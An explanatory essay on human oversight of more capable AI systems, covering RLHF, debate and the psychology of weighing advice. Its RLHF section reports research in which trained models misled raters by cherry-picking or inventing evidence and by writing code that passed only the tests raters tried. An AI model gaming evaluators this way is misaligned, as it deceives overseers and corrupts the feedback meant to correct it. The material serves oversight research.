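# What makes a good human overseer of a more capable AI advisor

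## Why people are asked to judge AI systems that know more than they do

A human overseer of an AI system decides whether to accept, correct or reject what the system produces. A doctor who reads a machine's suggested diagnosis before acting on it is an overseer, and so is a programmer who reviews code written by an AI agent. Other overseers, called raters, never act on the output. They compare or grade answers, and developers use their judgments as data for training and evaluating AI systems. Overseers of every kind now often face systems that know more about the subject than they do, which raises the question of what, apart from subject knowledge, makes one person better at the job than another. AI safety researchers have asked this since at least 2019. Psychologists have spent much longer studying a related question, how people use advice, though mostly with human advisors.

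### How a verdict becomes training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to shape an AI system's behavior using human opinions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. Labelers first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. Labelers then ranked several of the model's outputs from best to worst, and the researchers used those rankings to train the model further. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

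No company can afford to have people judge every output during training. So developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what a rater would say. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes this model as a surrogate for the human. A few thousand human verdicts can therefore steer training on outputs that no person reads. But the reward model also learns the raters' bad habits. If raters tend to approve long or assertive answers, the reward model picks up that preference, and the AI system is rewarded for length and assertiveness.

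Human judgments are also used to evaluate finished systems. On the public site Chatbot Arena, users ask a question, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. In everyday use, an overseer's judgment may be the last check before a diagnosis or a piece of code is used.

All three uses run into trouble when people can't tell a good answer from a plausible one, but training has a special problem because it selects for whatever wins approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect by asking people to judge outputs from language models before and after RLHF, without telling them which version had produced each output. In one task, the model answered a two-option question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the rater had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other, the model wrote a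 program, and the rater had ten minutes to judge it and could write tests and run the code.

After RLHF, raters approved the programs 14.3 percentage points more often, though the programs were barely more correct. The raters' error rate on programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On the reading task, where the reward model was trained on earlier human judgments of the same kind of question, their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

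The researchers did not set out to train a deceptive model, but the raters' comments show that on the reading task the trained model had learned to cherry-pick evidence for wrong answers or make it up. On the programming task, raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. It learned to write programs that passed the sort of test a rater would try and failed others.

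These were small models, with seven billion parameters, and the raters lacked time rather than ability, since other people working without a time limit had established the correct answers to the reading questions. Applying the result to raters who face a system that knows more than they do is therefore an extrapolation. It seems fairly safe, because the incentive to look right is the same and the raters are less able to tell when an answer only looks right.

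### When the advisor is the stronger party

A recent test in medicine measured the gap. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) announced the results of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that starts with little information, decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revises its diagnosis as results come in. On 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it named the expected diagnosis 83% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more ordinary emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

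The cases were simulated and the physicians were generalists working alone, so a team of specialists might have narrowed the gap. The study also didn't test oversight, because it didn't ask the physicians to review the system's diagnoses. Still, a generalist who had to sign off on such a diagnosis would be checking an advisor that is right more than twice as often as they are. AI systems also increasingly exceed human performance in competition mathematics and coding, according to *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. The proposal also states that in many domains the people giving feedback can no longer evaluate whether an output is correct or safe.

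### Are people good enough as judges?

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) anticipated that people would have to judge AI systems that know more than they do, and asked what this would require of the human judges. They wrote years before AI systems could argue well. Their main case is debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers, a person decides which gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner.

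A judge can often follow an argument that they could not have come up with. "AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two systems that disagree about whether someone should go on vacation to Alaska or Bali. One objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The other replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to have thought of passports to see that the reply answers the objection. If lies are harder to defend than truths, honesty is the best strategy in such a debate, and a person can supervise systems that know far more than the person does.

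Whether debate works depends on the judge. Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A judge who drops a bias once someone points it out can, with the honest debater's help, reach answers beyond their unaided ability. A judge with strong confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, may welcome misleading evidence and ignore the rebuttal. In that case, the winning strategy is to feed the bias, and debaters will learn it through training. This suggests that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails for those below it. Irving and Askell offer this threshold only as an intuition. The range of ability between failure and success could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much from question to question that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

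Researchers ran two informal debates that illustrate the problem. In the first, two experts argued about a question in theoretical computer science, one of them lying, and a layperson judged. The judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest expert had little chance to find out what the judge was thinking and never corrected the mistake. In the second debate, on a different question, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest side. Two debates prove very little, but the judge's lack of expertise was evidently not the only problem in the first.

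Irving and Askell then borrow an idea from forecasting, where tournaments had turned up "superforecasters", amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals. Perhaps there are "superjudges" too, whom researchers could find, train or assemble into teams. Whether there are depends on several things that they leave to experiment:

- **Can anyone tell good judges from bad ones?** Candidate filters include comparing a person's verdicts with those of other judges, of people who had more time, or of known experts. Ideally a filter would work without an answer key, but researchers need an answer key to find out whether it works.
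- **Does the ability carry over from one subject to another?** The point of the exercise is to get trustworthy verdicts on questions where nobody has the answer. A judge tested on known answers in history or biology is of use there only if the skill transfers. Irving and Askell stress that judging ability differs from knowledge. Expertise often fails to generalize across domains, they note, but skill at evaluating arguments might.
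- **Can people learn it?** They list practice, peer review, debiasing and formal training in mapping out arguments, without evidence yet on which works best.

They also point to a difficulty with any test for selecting judges. The test needs to show how a judge does against a debater who is very good at winning. Someone who sees through clumsy liars may be helpless against a practiced one, so a test with weak opponents will overstate the ability of the people who take it. Most social scientists have to take people as they are, but the designer of an oversight scheme can train the raters and drop those who still judge badly, provided that the filter doesn't introduce a bias of its own.

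*Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), has since restated the problem in a form that doesn't depend on debate. It assumes that a model's outputs have some true quality, which is knowable in principle even if nobody can see it immediately. Human raters express preferences about those outputs, and developers use the preferences to align the model. The model knows more about the task than the raters do, and more than any AI systems that assist them. The problem is how developers can still end up with a model that produces good outputs. AISI gives the example of a model that writes code for people who can't tell from reading it whether it will run. Methods meant to let weaker judges supervise more capable AI systems are called scalable oversight.

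AISI calls the problem "systematic human error". The word "systematic" matters because pooling many verdicts tends to cancel out raters' random slips but not the errors they share, and a vote can make shared errors worse. If 25 raters vote independently and each has a 58.5% chance of being wrong on each question, the figure Wen and colleagues measured after training, the majority will be wrong about 80% of the time. Hiring more raters of the same kind does not fix this, which is one reason to ask who the raters are.

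### The judge-advisor experiment

Few experiments have yet studied people who supervise much stronger AI systems. Much of the evidence on what good judges do comes from an older design in psychology, the judge-advisor experiment.

The experimenter asks a participant, the judge, for a number that the judge is unlikely to know exactly, such as the distance between two cities. Say the judge answers 600 km. The experimenter then shows the judge an advisor's estimate, 1,000 km, and invites a revision. The judge settles on 700 km. The weight of advice is the share of the distance toward the advice that the judge has moved:

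weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

In this example, the score is (700 − 600) ÷ (1,000 − 600) = 0.25. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, one who adopts it scores 1, and one who averages the two estimates scores 0.5. (If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero and the trial has no score.) The experimenter knows the true distance, so they can also check whether the judge moved far enough. If the cities are 950 km apart, the judge's error fell from 350 km to 250 km. Averaging the two estimates would have reduced it to 150 km, and adopting the advice would have reduced it to 50 km.

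The judge in this example shows egocentric discounting, the habit of giving advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. It is one of the two central concepts in Yaniv and Kleinberger's *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000). Participants in such experiments would generally earn more by taking more advice. But *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a chapter of a doctoral thesis, adds that the same people also live outside the laboratory, where too much trust can do them serious harm. The results should also be applied to AI with care because the advisors were mostly human. Baines, Dalal and colleagues, in *Advice from artificial intelligence*, found that nobody had yet reviewed, across disciplines, how advice from AI compares with advice from people.

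### Taking advice well and overseeing well

The larger difference between these experiments and oversight is the measure of success. A person takes advice well if they end up with an accurate answer, but oversees well only if they catch the advisor's failures. With a strong advisor, a person can end up with mostly accurate answers while catching none of its failures.

The system was right on about 252 of the 304 hard medical cases and wrong on about 52. Suppose two physicians, invented here along with their scores, review its diagnoses. The first accepts everything. Her final answers are right 83% of the time, far above what physicians achieved on their own. She is hard to fault as a user of advice, but she catches none of the 52 errors. The second rejects 40 of the 52 wrong diagnoses, but also 60 of the right ones, and replaces each with her own. Her replacements are correct in 15 of the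 40 cases where the system was wrong. Her final accuracy is 207 out of 304, or 68%, so her patients would have done better with the first physician.

The second physician is much more useful as a rater, though. She approves 76% of the right diagnoses and 23% of the wrong ones, so her verdicts give a developer information to train on. The first physician's verdicts provide none, and neither would those of a colleague who caught all 52 errors by rejecting everything. The second physician would also look better in the clinic if her rejections sent cases to a panel of specialists instead of replacing the system's diagnosis with her own. The panel would see 100 cases, and 12 errors would get past her instead of all 52.

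An average weight of advice can hide whether a judge tells good advice from bad. Suppose an advisor's estimates are good half the time and badly wrong the other half. A judge who moves halfway toward every estimate and a judge who adopts the good ones in full and ignores the bad ones both have an average weight of advice of 0.5, but only the second has caught any errors.

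## How people weigh advice and how much weight they should give it

When two people are about equally knowledgeable and make their mistakes independently, the best policy is to average their estimates, because their errors partly cancel. In experiments, most people give advice less weight than their own estimate. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that judges gave good advisors more weight than poor ones but discounted both.

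*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) compared the weight people gave advice with the weight that would have made their answers most accurate. Thirty undergraduates estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw each question again, along with their own answer and another student's, and could change their minds. Accurate final answers earned a bonus. On average, the students moved 27% of the way toward the advice. Yaniv used the true dates to calculate the best weight for each question, and these weights averaged 44%.

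Giving the advice too little weight reduced accuracy surprisingly little. The students' average error fell from 56.2 years to 44.8 after they saw the advice. If they had moved another 17 percentage points toward the advice on every question, their error would have fallen by only a further 3% to 6%. When the advisor is a peer, most of the benefit comes from considering a second opinion at all, and the exact weight hardly matters. This no longer holds when the advisor is much better than the judge.

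Students who knew more gave advice less weight. The more accurate half moved 20% of the way toward the advice, and the less accurate half moved 33%. In a second experiment, with 48 students, Yaniv varied how far the advice lay from the student's own answer. The more accurate half moved 33% of the way toward nearby advice but only 17% toward distant advice. The less accurate half moved 44% toward nearby advice and 49% toward distant advice. Yaniv suggests that a knowledgeable person who meets a very different answer thinks "I guess the advisor is wrong", while a less knowledgeable one thinks "I guess I am wrong".

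Discounting advice that is far from one's own answer is reasonable among students, since a well-informed student's answer is usually close to the truth. But a specialist who did the same with an AI that knew more than any specialist would most heavily discount the advice they could learn the most from. The evidence on whether people discount distant advice is mixed, though. *Context of advice*, a chapter of Jaquiery's doctoral thesis, reviews experiments in which distant advice had more influence than nearby advice, and others in which moderately distant advice had the most influence.

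### What changes the weight

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 39% of the way toward the advice. They moved 32% when the experimenter's description of the advisor suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The difference between the neutral and low-quality descriptions was barely detectable.

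Nothing else had an effect of its own on the overall weight. Age, gender and the individualism of the participants' culture made no difference. Payment for accuracy also made no difference once the analysis accounted for the advisor's description. The number of advisors and whether people could refuse the advice didn't matter either, but few studies had varied them. The kind of question mattered only when the description of the advisor was neutral. People then moved 55% of the way toward the advice on subjective or uncertain matters, such as stock forecasts, and 35% on questions with a definite answer.

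Bailey and colleagues' findings are less useful for selecting overseers than they appear, because they had only one sample of people over 65 and did not analyze the judge's expertise or personality, the traits a recruiter would most want to know about. They also conclude that people respond to how good an advisor seems and not to how good the advice is. That may well be right, but they could code the accuracy of the advice for only 35% of the effects and left it out of their combined analysis.

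A weight of 50% is right for an advisor who is as good as the judge, and a better advisor deserves more. A weight of 48% for a high-quality advisor may therefore be too low, and people may underuse their best advisors even when the average weight seems about right.

Studies outside this kind of experiment also usually find that people underuse advice. *Social information use and social information waste* (Morin, Jacquet and colleagues, 2021) reviewed five experimental tasks and found 45 studies in which people underused information from others and four in which they overused it. Yet people also give weight to advice that deserves none. *Context of advice* describes an experiment by Schultze and colleagues (2017) in which participants knew that the "advice" came from a random number generator, but it still influenced them about as much as advice from people not presented as experts. People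 seem to start from a moderate weight and adjust it too little in either direction.

### Choosing, averaging and everything between

An average weight of 39% may describe few people. In Yaniv's first experiment, 58% of the 450 individual answers showed a weight of 0.3 or less, 22% showed a weight of 0.7 or more, and 20% fell in between, around an even split. Soll and Larrick (2009) found a similar pattern in four experiments. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) reports that people in those experiments either kept their own estimate or adopted the advisor's in close to half of all cases. They took a simple average in about 20% and apparently used some other mixture in the rest.

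Himmelstein (2022) built a statistical model of this pattern that treats taking advice as two decisions. A person first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, which takes little effort. Only someone who compromises then makes the harder judgment of how far to move. When Himmelstein reanalyzed three earlier studies, the weights people gave advice had three peaks in each study, rather than the single peak that an average suggests.

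*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) applied this "dual hurdle" model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Overall, people compromised most often and adopted advice in full fairly rarely. But the mix varied a great deal between people and between studies, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. These findings don't contradict Soll and Larrick, who count both declining advice and adopting it in full as "choosing".

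Suppose a training course for overseers raises the average weight they give to a good advisor from 0.3 to 0.4. The course may have persuaded some of them to stop dismissing advice unread, or it may have moved habitual compromisers slightly closer to the advice. Most overseers have to decide whether to accept or reject an answer, and only the first change has much to do with that decision.

### Why people favor their own opinion

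Overconfidence can explain only part of why people give advice too little weight. People who overestimate their own ability will give too little weight to others' opinions even when they combine opinions sensibly. Confidence is also associated with discounting advice. In an experiment by Gino and Moore (2007), people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph and took more advice when the photograph was blurry. But Soll and Mannes asked people to rate their own ability against the advisor's, and found that they took less advice than even their own ratings justified.

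Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons behind their own opinion but can't see the advisor's, so their own answer seems to have more evidence behind it. This would explain why the well-informed students, who could recall more in support of their answers, took less advice. It also fits another finding by Schultze and colleagues, that judges discounted advice less after thinking of reasons it might be right.

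Trouche and colleagues (2018) found a serious problem with the idea that people favor their own estimates because they know the reasons behind them. They secretly swapped the labels, so that participants saw the advisor's number as their own first estimate and their own number as the advice. Participants favored the number they believed was theirs, even though their actual reasons supported the other one. An earlier experiment by Harvey and Harries (2004) used a similar swap to rule out anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number that comes to mind, as the explanation.

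People seem to favor an opinion because it is their own. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, found that people often ignored advice when they revised their own estimate but averaged when they combined the estimates of two other people, although they had received identical feedback about everyone's past accuracy. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) likewise argue that holding a prior opinion biases how people weigh the opinions of others. So people can combine estimates well, but they do it badly when one of the estimates is their own.

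*Context of advice* discusses other possible explanations for why people discount advice. One is naive realism, the belief that one sees the world as it is and that anyone who disagrees must be biased. This would explain why people resist advice but not why they move toward it at all. Another is reluctance to waste the effort already spent on a first answer. If that were the cause, people should discount advice more after working harder on their first answer, but Jaquiery found no study that had tested this.

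#### Discounting as a safeguard

Jaquiery doubts that discounting advice is a mistake. Outside the laboratory, advisors may have different goals from the judge, or may not try very hard. A colleague who hopes for the same promotion may advise you not to apply. Even a friend who means well will think less carefully about your vacation than you do, and may explain their suggestion badly. People who bring a general caution about advice into an experiment will look irrational, because the experimenter has removed the risks that justified it. Trouche and colleagues had made a similar argument about advisors with interests of their own.

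In *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, Jaquiery tested the idea in an evolutionary simulation with 1,000 agents per generation. Each agent made 60 decisions, combining its own estimates with other agents' advice according to an inherited weight, and more accurate agents left more offspring. When the advice was honest and came from equally able agents, the population in longer runs evolved to weight advice and their own estimates equally. When between 0.6% and 0.9% of the advice was wildly misleading, agents evolved to keep 70% to 80% of the weight on their own estimates, which is about what people do in experiments. At those rates, most agents would never receive any misleading advice. Honest advice that was about 30% noisier than the agents' own estimates had the same effect. Some discounting evolved even among honest, equally able agents who expressed their confidence on different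 scales.

A simulation like this shows only that discounting could have evolved for such reasons. The agents also couldn't learn whom to trust or recognise absurd advice. People can, and *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* reports an experiment on whether they do. Participants received advice about dates from two advisors whose answers a computer generated in the same way. Jaquiery told them that one advisor would always do its best and that the other might sometimes mislead them. Even when participants rated an answer as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the "always honest" advisor and 0.48 if it came from the other. The analysis covered only 17 people, after three exclusions, but an earlier run of the same design had produced the same results.

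If Jaquiery is right, telling overseers to trust advice more is not obviously an improvement. Old reasons to distrust advisors can also apply to AI systems in new forms, as when training rewards a model for seeming right. But discounting all advice equally is a crude defense, because overseers lose part of the benefit of every good answer and still move some way toward every bad one.

### When the advisor is a machine

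Psychologists studied advice from machines long before chatbots. In a stock-forecasting experiment by Önkal and colleagues (2009), people gave identical advice less weight when they believed it came from a statistical model rather than a human expert. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) described the best-known form of this reluctance, algorithm aversion. As *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) summarizes the finding, people discount an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even if it outperforms humans. Logg and colleagues (2019) reported the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in which people follow the same advice more readily when they think an algorithm produced it.

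The two findings can both be true, because a person may start out with a high opinion of algorithms and lose it after seeing one fail. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) concludes from earlier research that attitudes depend on context and that aversion to algorithms is often stronger among experts in the field.

People can also easily mistake ordinary discounting of advice for a dislike of machines. Kostopoulou (2026), in *Advice taking in medical decision making*, notes that clinicians often prefer their own judgment to a statistical algorithm, and draws on research about egocentric discounting to explore why. A doctor who overrules an algorithm might have overruled a colleague just as quickly. To tell which explanation is right, an experimenter has to present the same advice both as an algorithm's and as a colleague's.

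In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, Zhang (2023) had 118 students answer 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 academic subjects. The students saw advice from a GPT model and could change their answers. Neither the advice's supposed source (an "AI chatbot" or a human "expert") nor a written justification significantly affected how much weight they gave it. More worryingly for oversight, they gave wrong advice about as much weight as right advice.

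Later work has not found that people consistently give advice more or less weight because it comes from a language model. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made forecasts with help from AI systems or a human expert. The average weight of advice was 0.41 for a personal AI assistant and 0.44 for the human, close to Bailey and colleagues' overall figure of 0.39, and the experiment did not establish that the advisor's label affected the weight. When two sources advised at once, participants still gave about a third of the weight to their own first forecast.

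Small differences between such numbers may reflect only how they were calculated. In the same experiment, the weight for the human expert was 0.44 when the researchers averaged participants' individual scores, but 0.55 when they fitted a single weight to all the forecasts. The second method gives more influence to cases where the advice was far from the participant's own forecast.

People's opinions of AI advice do not reliably predict how they use it. In five experiments with 1,722 participants, *Me vs. the machine?* found a bias against ChatGPT's advice, but only when people knew where the advice came from. That bias may since have reversed. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a donation decision with a language model or another person. They rated the language models as more rational, trustworthy and convincing. Yet donations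 did not differ between the two groups, or from those of people who had received no advice. Only 64% of participants with a human advisor believed they were talking to a person.

People can follow advice much more readily outside estimation tasks. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a randomized trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice. This figure isn't comparable with a weight of advice of 0.75, because it is self-reported and people who ask a chatbot what to do may not have an initial opinion. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which people accepted so many wrong AI answers that their accuracy fell from 27% to 9%.

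Overseers may discount an AI system's advice when they have already committed to an answer, and defer to it when they haven't. So we can't assume they will discount it just because people discount advice from each other.

### How much weight advice deserves

To tell whether people use too little advice, we need to know how much they should use. For numerical estimates, a formula gives the right amount. Let J and A be the typical sizes of the judge's and advisor's errors (technically, the standard errors of their estimates), and let r be the correlation between those errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and positive if they tend to go in the same direction. The formula assumes that neither person systematically guesses too high or too low.

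If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, the final error is (1 − w) times the judge's error plus w times the advisor's. Squaring this and taking the average gives

mean squared error = (1 − w)²J² + w²A² + 2w(1 − w)rJA

To find the lowest point of this curve, set its slope with respect to w to zero and solve:

best weight on advice = (J² − rJA) ÷ (J² + A² − 2rJA)

If the judge and advisor are equally accurate, the optimal weight on the advice is 0.5, which is why researchers often use an even split as their benchmark. If their errors are independent, the formula simplifies to J² ÷ (J² + A²), as Bednarik and Schultze derive, so when the judge's average squared error (J²) is three times the advisor's (A²), the advice should get 75% of the weight.

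The table shows the mean squared error for several weights when the advisor is much better than the judge (J = 20 and A = 5), first with independent errors and then with modestly correlated ones.

| Weight on advice | Mean squared error, r = 0 | Mean squared error, r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the advice) | 400 | 400 |
| 0.39 (the average in Bailey and colleagues) | 153 | 165 |
| 0.48 (their figure for high-quality advisors) | 114 | 126 |
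| 0.94 | 23.5 | 26.3 |
| 1 (adopt the advice) | 25 | 25 |

If the judge's and advisor's errors are independent, the best weight to put on the advisor's estimate is 0.94. Using that weight gives a mean squared error of 23.5, which is 6% lower than the 25 the judge would get by simply deferring to the advisor. People typically move 48% of the way toward the estimate of an advisor they think highly of. A judge who does this has a mean squared error of 114, which makes their typical error more than twice the advisor's.

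When the correlation r equals A ÷ J, which is 0.25 here, the best weight is exactly 1 and the judge's own estimate adds nothing. At higher correlations, the formula gives a weight above 1, which means the judge moves past the advice, away from their own first guess. Nobody is likely to know the correlation well enough to try that. But some correlation is plausible between a person and a language model trained on writing by similar people.

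In Soll and Larrick's model, whether averaging two estimates beats choosing one depends on how much the judge and advisor differ in ability, how well the judge can tell who is better, and how much their information overlaps. Averaging is more accurate in most ordinary situations, but choosing is better when the difference in ability is large and easy to see, especially if both people share a bias. If their errors are independent, averaging gives a lower mean squared error than adopting the advice only when the judge's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the advisor's, and in the example it is four times as large.

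The ideal weight of 0.94 is also not a realistic target, because a judge has to guess how much better the advisor is. Bednarik and Schultze show that if the judge guesses badly, a weighted estimate can be worse than simple choosing or averaging. In the example, the advisor's mean squared error is one-sixteenth of the judge's. Suppose the judge believes it is three-sixteenths, which is still a huge advantage for the advisor. The judge then gives the advice a weight of 0.84 and has a mean squared error of 27.7, which is higher than if the judge had copied the advisor's answer.

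#### What is left for the overseer

If an advisor is far better than its overseer, the overseer can add almost nothing by mixing in their own opinion. Often they can't combine the two opinions at all. For example, a doctor can't partly accept a diagnosis, and a programmer has to merge the code or send it back. In an experiment on judging a language model's answers, *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no evidence that people who worked with the model were more accurate than the model alone.

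An overseer can still add a great deal by recognizing when the advisor has failed. Suppose that 98 of every 100 estimates from the advisor in the example have a typical error of 3, and the other two are off by about 28. The mean squared error is still about 25. An overseer who spots the two failures and substitutes their own mediocre estimates reduces it to about 17. That improvement is over five times what the best fixed weight achieves, and the overseer doesn't need to be more accurate than the advisor in general.

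Zonca and colleagues tested 89 people with seven artificial advisors, some better than the participant and some worse, some overconfident and some cautious. According to the University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026), participants gave their own judgment too much weight even when they were told how able they and the advisor were. They fell furthest short of the best possible result with the best advisors. In the university's account, their reasoning was roughly that the advisor knows more on average, "but not in this particular case".

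That is sometimes true, and an overseer is there to notice when it is. But the thought has to be right most of the time to be worth acting on. If the judge in the example catches both failures but also replaces two good estimates in every hundred, the mean squared error rises back to almost 25, and if the judge replaces three, it would have been better to accept every estimate.

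## How people decide whether an advisor is expert

To overrule a strong advisor at the right moments, an overseer needs some sign that a particular answer is bad. People who can't check an answer fall back on expertise cues, signs from which they infer how good the advisor is, such as a title, a confident tone or a good record. Probability theory gives the amount by which a cue should change a judge's mind:

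odds that the answer is right, given the cue = odds before × (share of right answers that come with the cue ÷ share of wrong answers that come with it)

Suppose an AI system is right 80% of the time, and it sounds sure in 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. When it sounds sure, the chance that it is right rises to 86%. When it hesitates, the chance falls to 50%, so the judge learns more from hesitation than from confidence. If the system sounded sure equally often whether right or wrong, its tone wouldn't help the judge tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Neither would anything else that stays the same from one answer to the next, such as the system's name, though a name may help a judge choose an advisor.

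### Titles and track records

In four experiments reported in *Evaluating expert advice in forecasting*, Önkal, Gönül and colleagues (2017) gave people forecasts from an advisor whose credibility came either from status or from the accuracy of earlier forecasts. Compared with a control group, people gave less weight to an advisor with low status, but no extra weight to one with high status. They gave extra weight to an advisor with a good track record, but no less weight to one with a poor record. The failure to discount a poor record is more worrying for oversight than the status result, because past errors are more direct evidence of an advisor's ability than a job title is.

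A professional title is evidence of expertise when someone competent awarded it and the question falls within its field. A medical license is a reason to trust a doctor's opinion about a rash, but not about a mortgage. A language model's closest equivalent is its developer's name or its leaderboard rank. Users can also instruct a model to answer as a cardiologist, but this is more likely to change its vocabulary than its knowledge.

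A track record is a better cue if the new questions resemble the old ones. For human advisors, the resemblance can be loose because human abilities are correlated. For example, a person who can solve differential equations can also count objects.

This assumption does not hold for language models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got only 85.8% of families right across all variants and repeated tries. Some of that drop is arithmetic, since an advisor who is right 97% of the time on each of four independent attempts gets all four right only 89% of the time. The gap was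 much larger among weaker models, one of which solved nearly every family at least once but only 18.6% of families consistently.

These figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Each family started with a question that at least one of five earlier models had already gotten wrong, and errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. An overseer who reads only text will see fewer of these failures. Still, an overseer who has watched a model solve hard problems can't infer that it got the easy steps right.

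A second problem is that accuracy scores don't show how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong guesses more than admissions of ignorance. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model can't answer correctly. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put this rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, but 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although only one model beat it on factual accuracy. The same model came first on *Humanity's First Exam*, with 92.4% of families consistently right, according to Faisal's *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks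 AI the Easiest Questions* (2026).

An advisor's guessing rate can matter more to a judge than its accuracy. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58% of the questions correctly. At its guessing rate of 11%, it gives about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions and declines the other 37, so 93% of the answers it gives are right. If it guessed as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, its accuracy would still be 58%, but it would give about 25 wrong answers per 100 questions, and only 70% of its answers would be right. Gemini 4 Argon answers fewer questions correctly than Carbon (48%), but about 96% of the answers it gives are right.

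Most overseers don't consult such tests, and judge a system by their own experience of it. How reliable that judgment is depends on the feedback they get. If nobody tells an overseer which of last month's answers turned out to be wrong, they will remember the system as having been right whenever its answers looked right.

### Confident wording and long explanations

AISI's research agenda observes that people can judge an expert's trustworthiness from surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness, even if they know little about the subject. It asks whether similar signals exist for AI. These cues work with human advisors because they are hard to fake. A bluffer tends to run out of details, and loses respect if caught sounding certain about something false. A language model, however, can easily produce three confident paragraphs on any subject.

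In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well people read such signals. They recruited 301 people online and showed each of them 40 questions with a language model's answers. Some groups saw multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Most of them knew less about the academic subjects than the models did, so this experiment comes closer to overseeing a more capable system than most studies of advice do.

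The researchers scored discrimination by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Those higher scores are probably inflated, because the researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of the models' confidence. Even so, the models had information about their own reliability that their explanations did not convey.

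In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. The model wrote that it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of its answer, regardless of its internal confidence, and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants trusted sure-sounding answers more than hesitant ones, and longer explanations more than shorter ones. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones: their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

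This is consistent with Zhang's finding that written justifications didn't significantly affect how students used an AI's advice, because a longer explanation may raise a person's rating of an answer without changing how they use it.

People respond to expressions of doubt, but the doubt a model expresses may not match its chances of being wrong. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matching them by keeping only the ratings where the model's wording happened to fit its internal confidence. In those cases, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their ratings came closer to the models' true accuracy. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, though. Knowing that an answer is probably wrong isn't enough to identify the right one, but it would have helped a rater who only had to approve or reject.

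These models are several generations old, and newer ones may express doubt more accurately. But if training also rewards models for sounding assertive, their confidence is a weaker sign that they are right.

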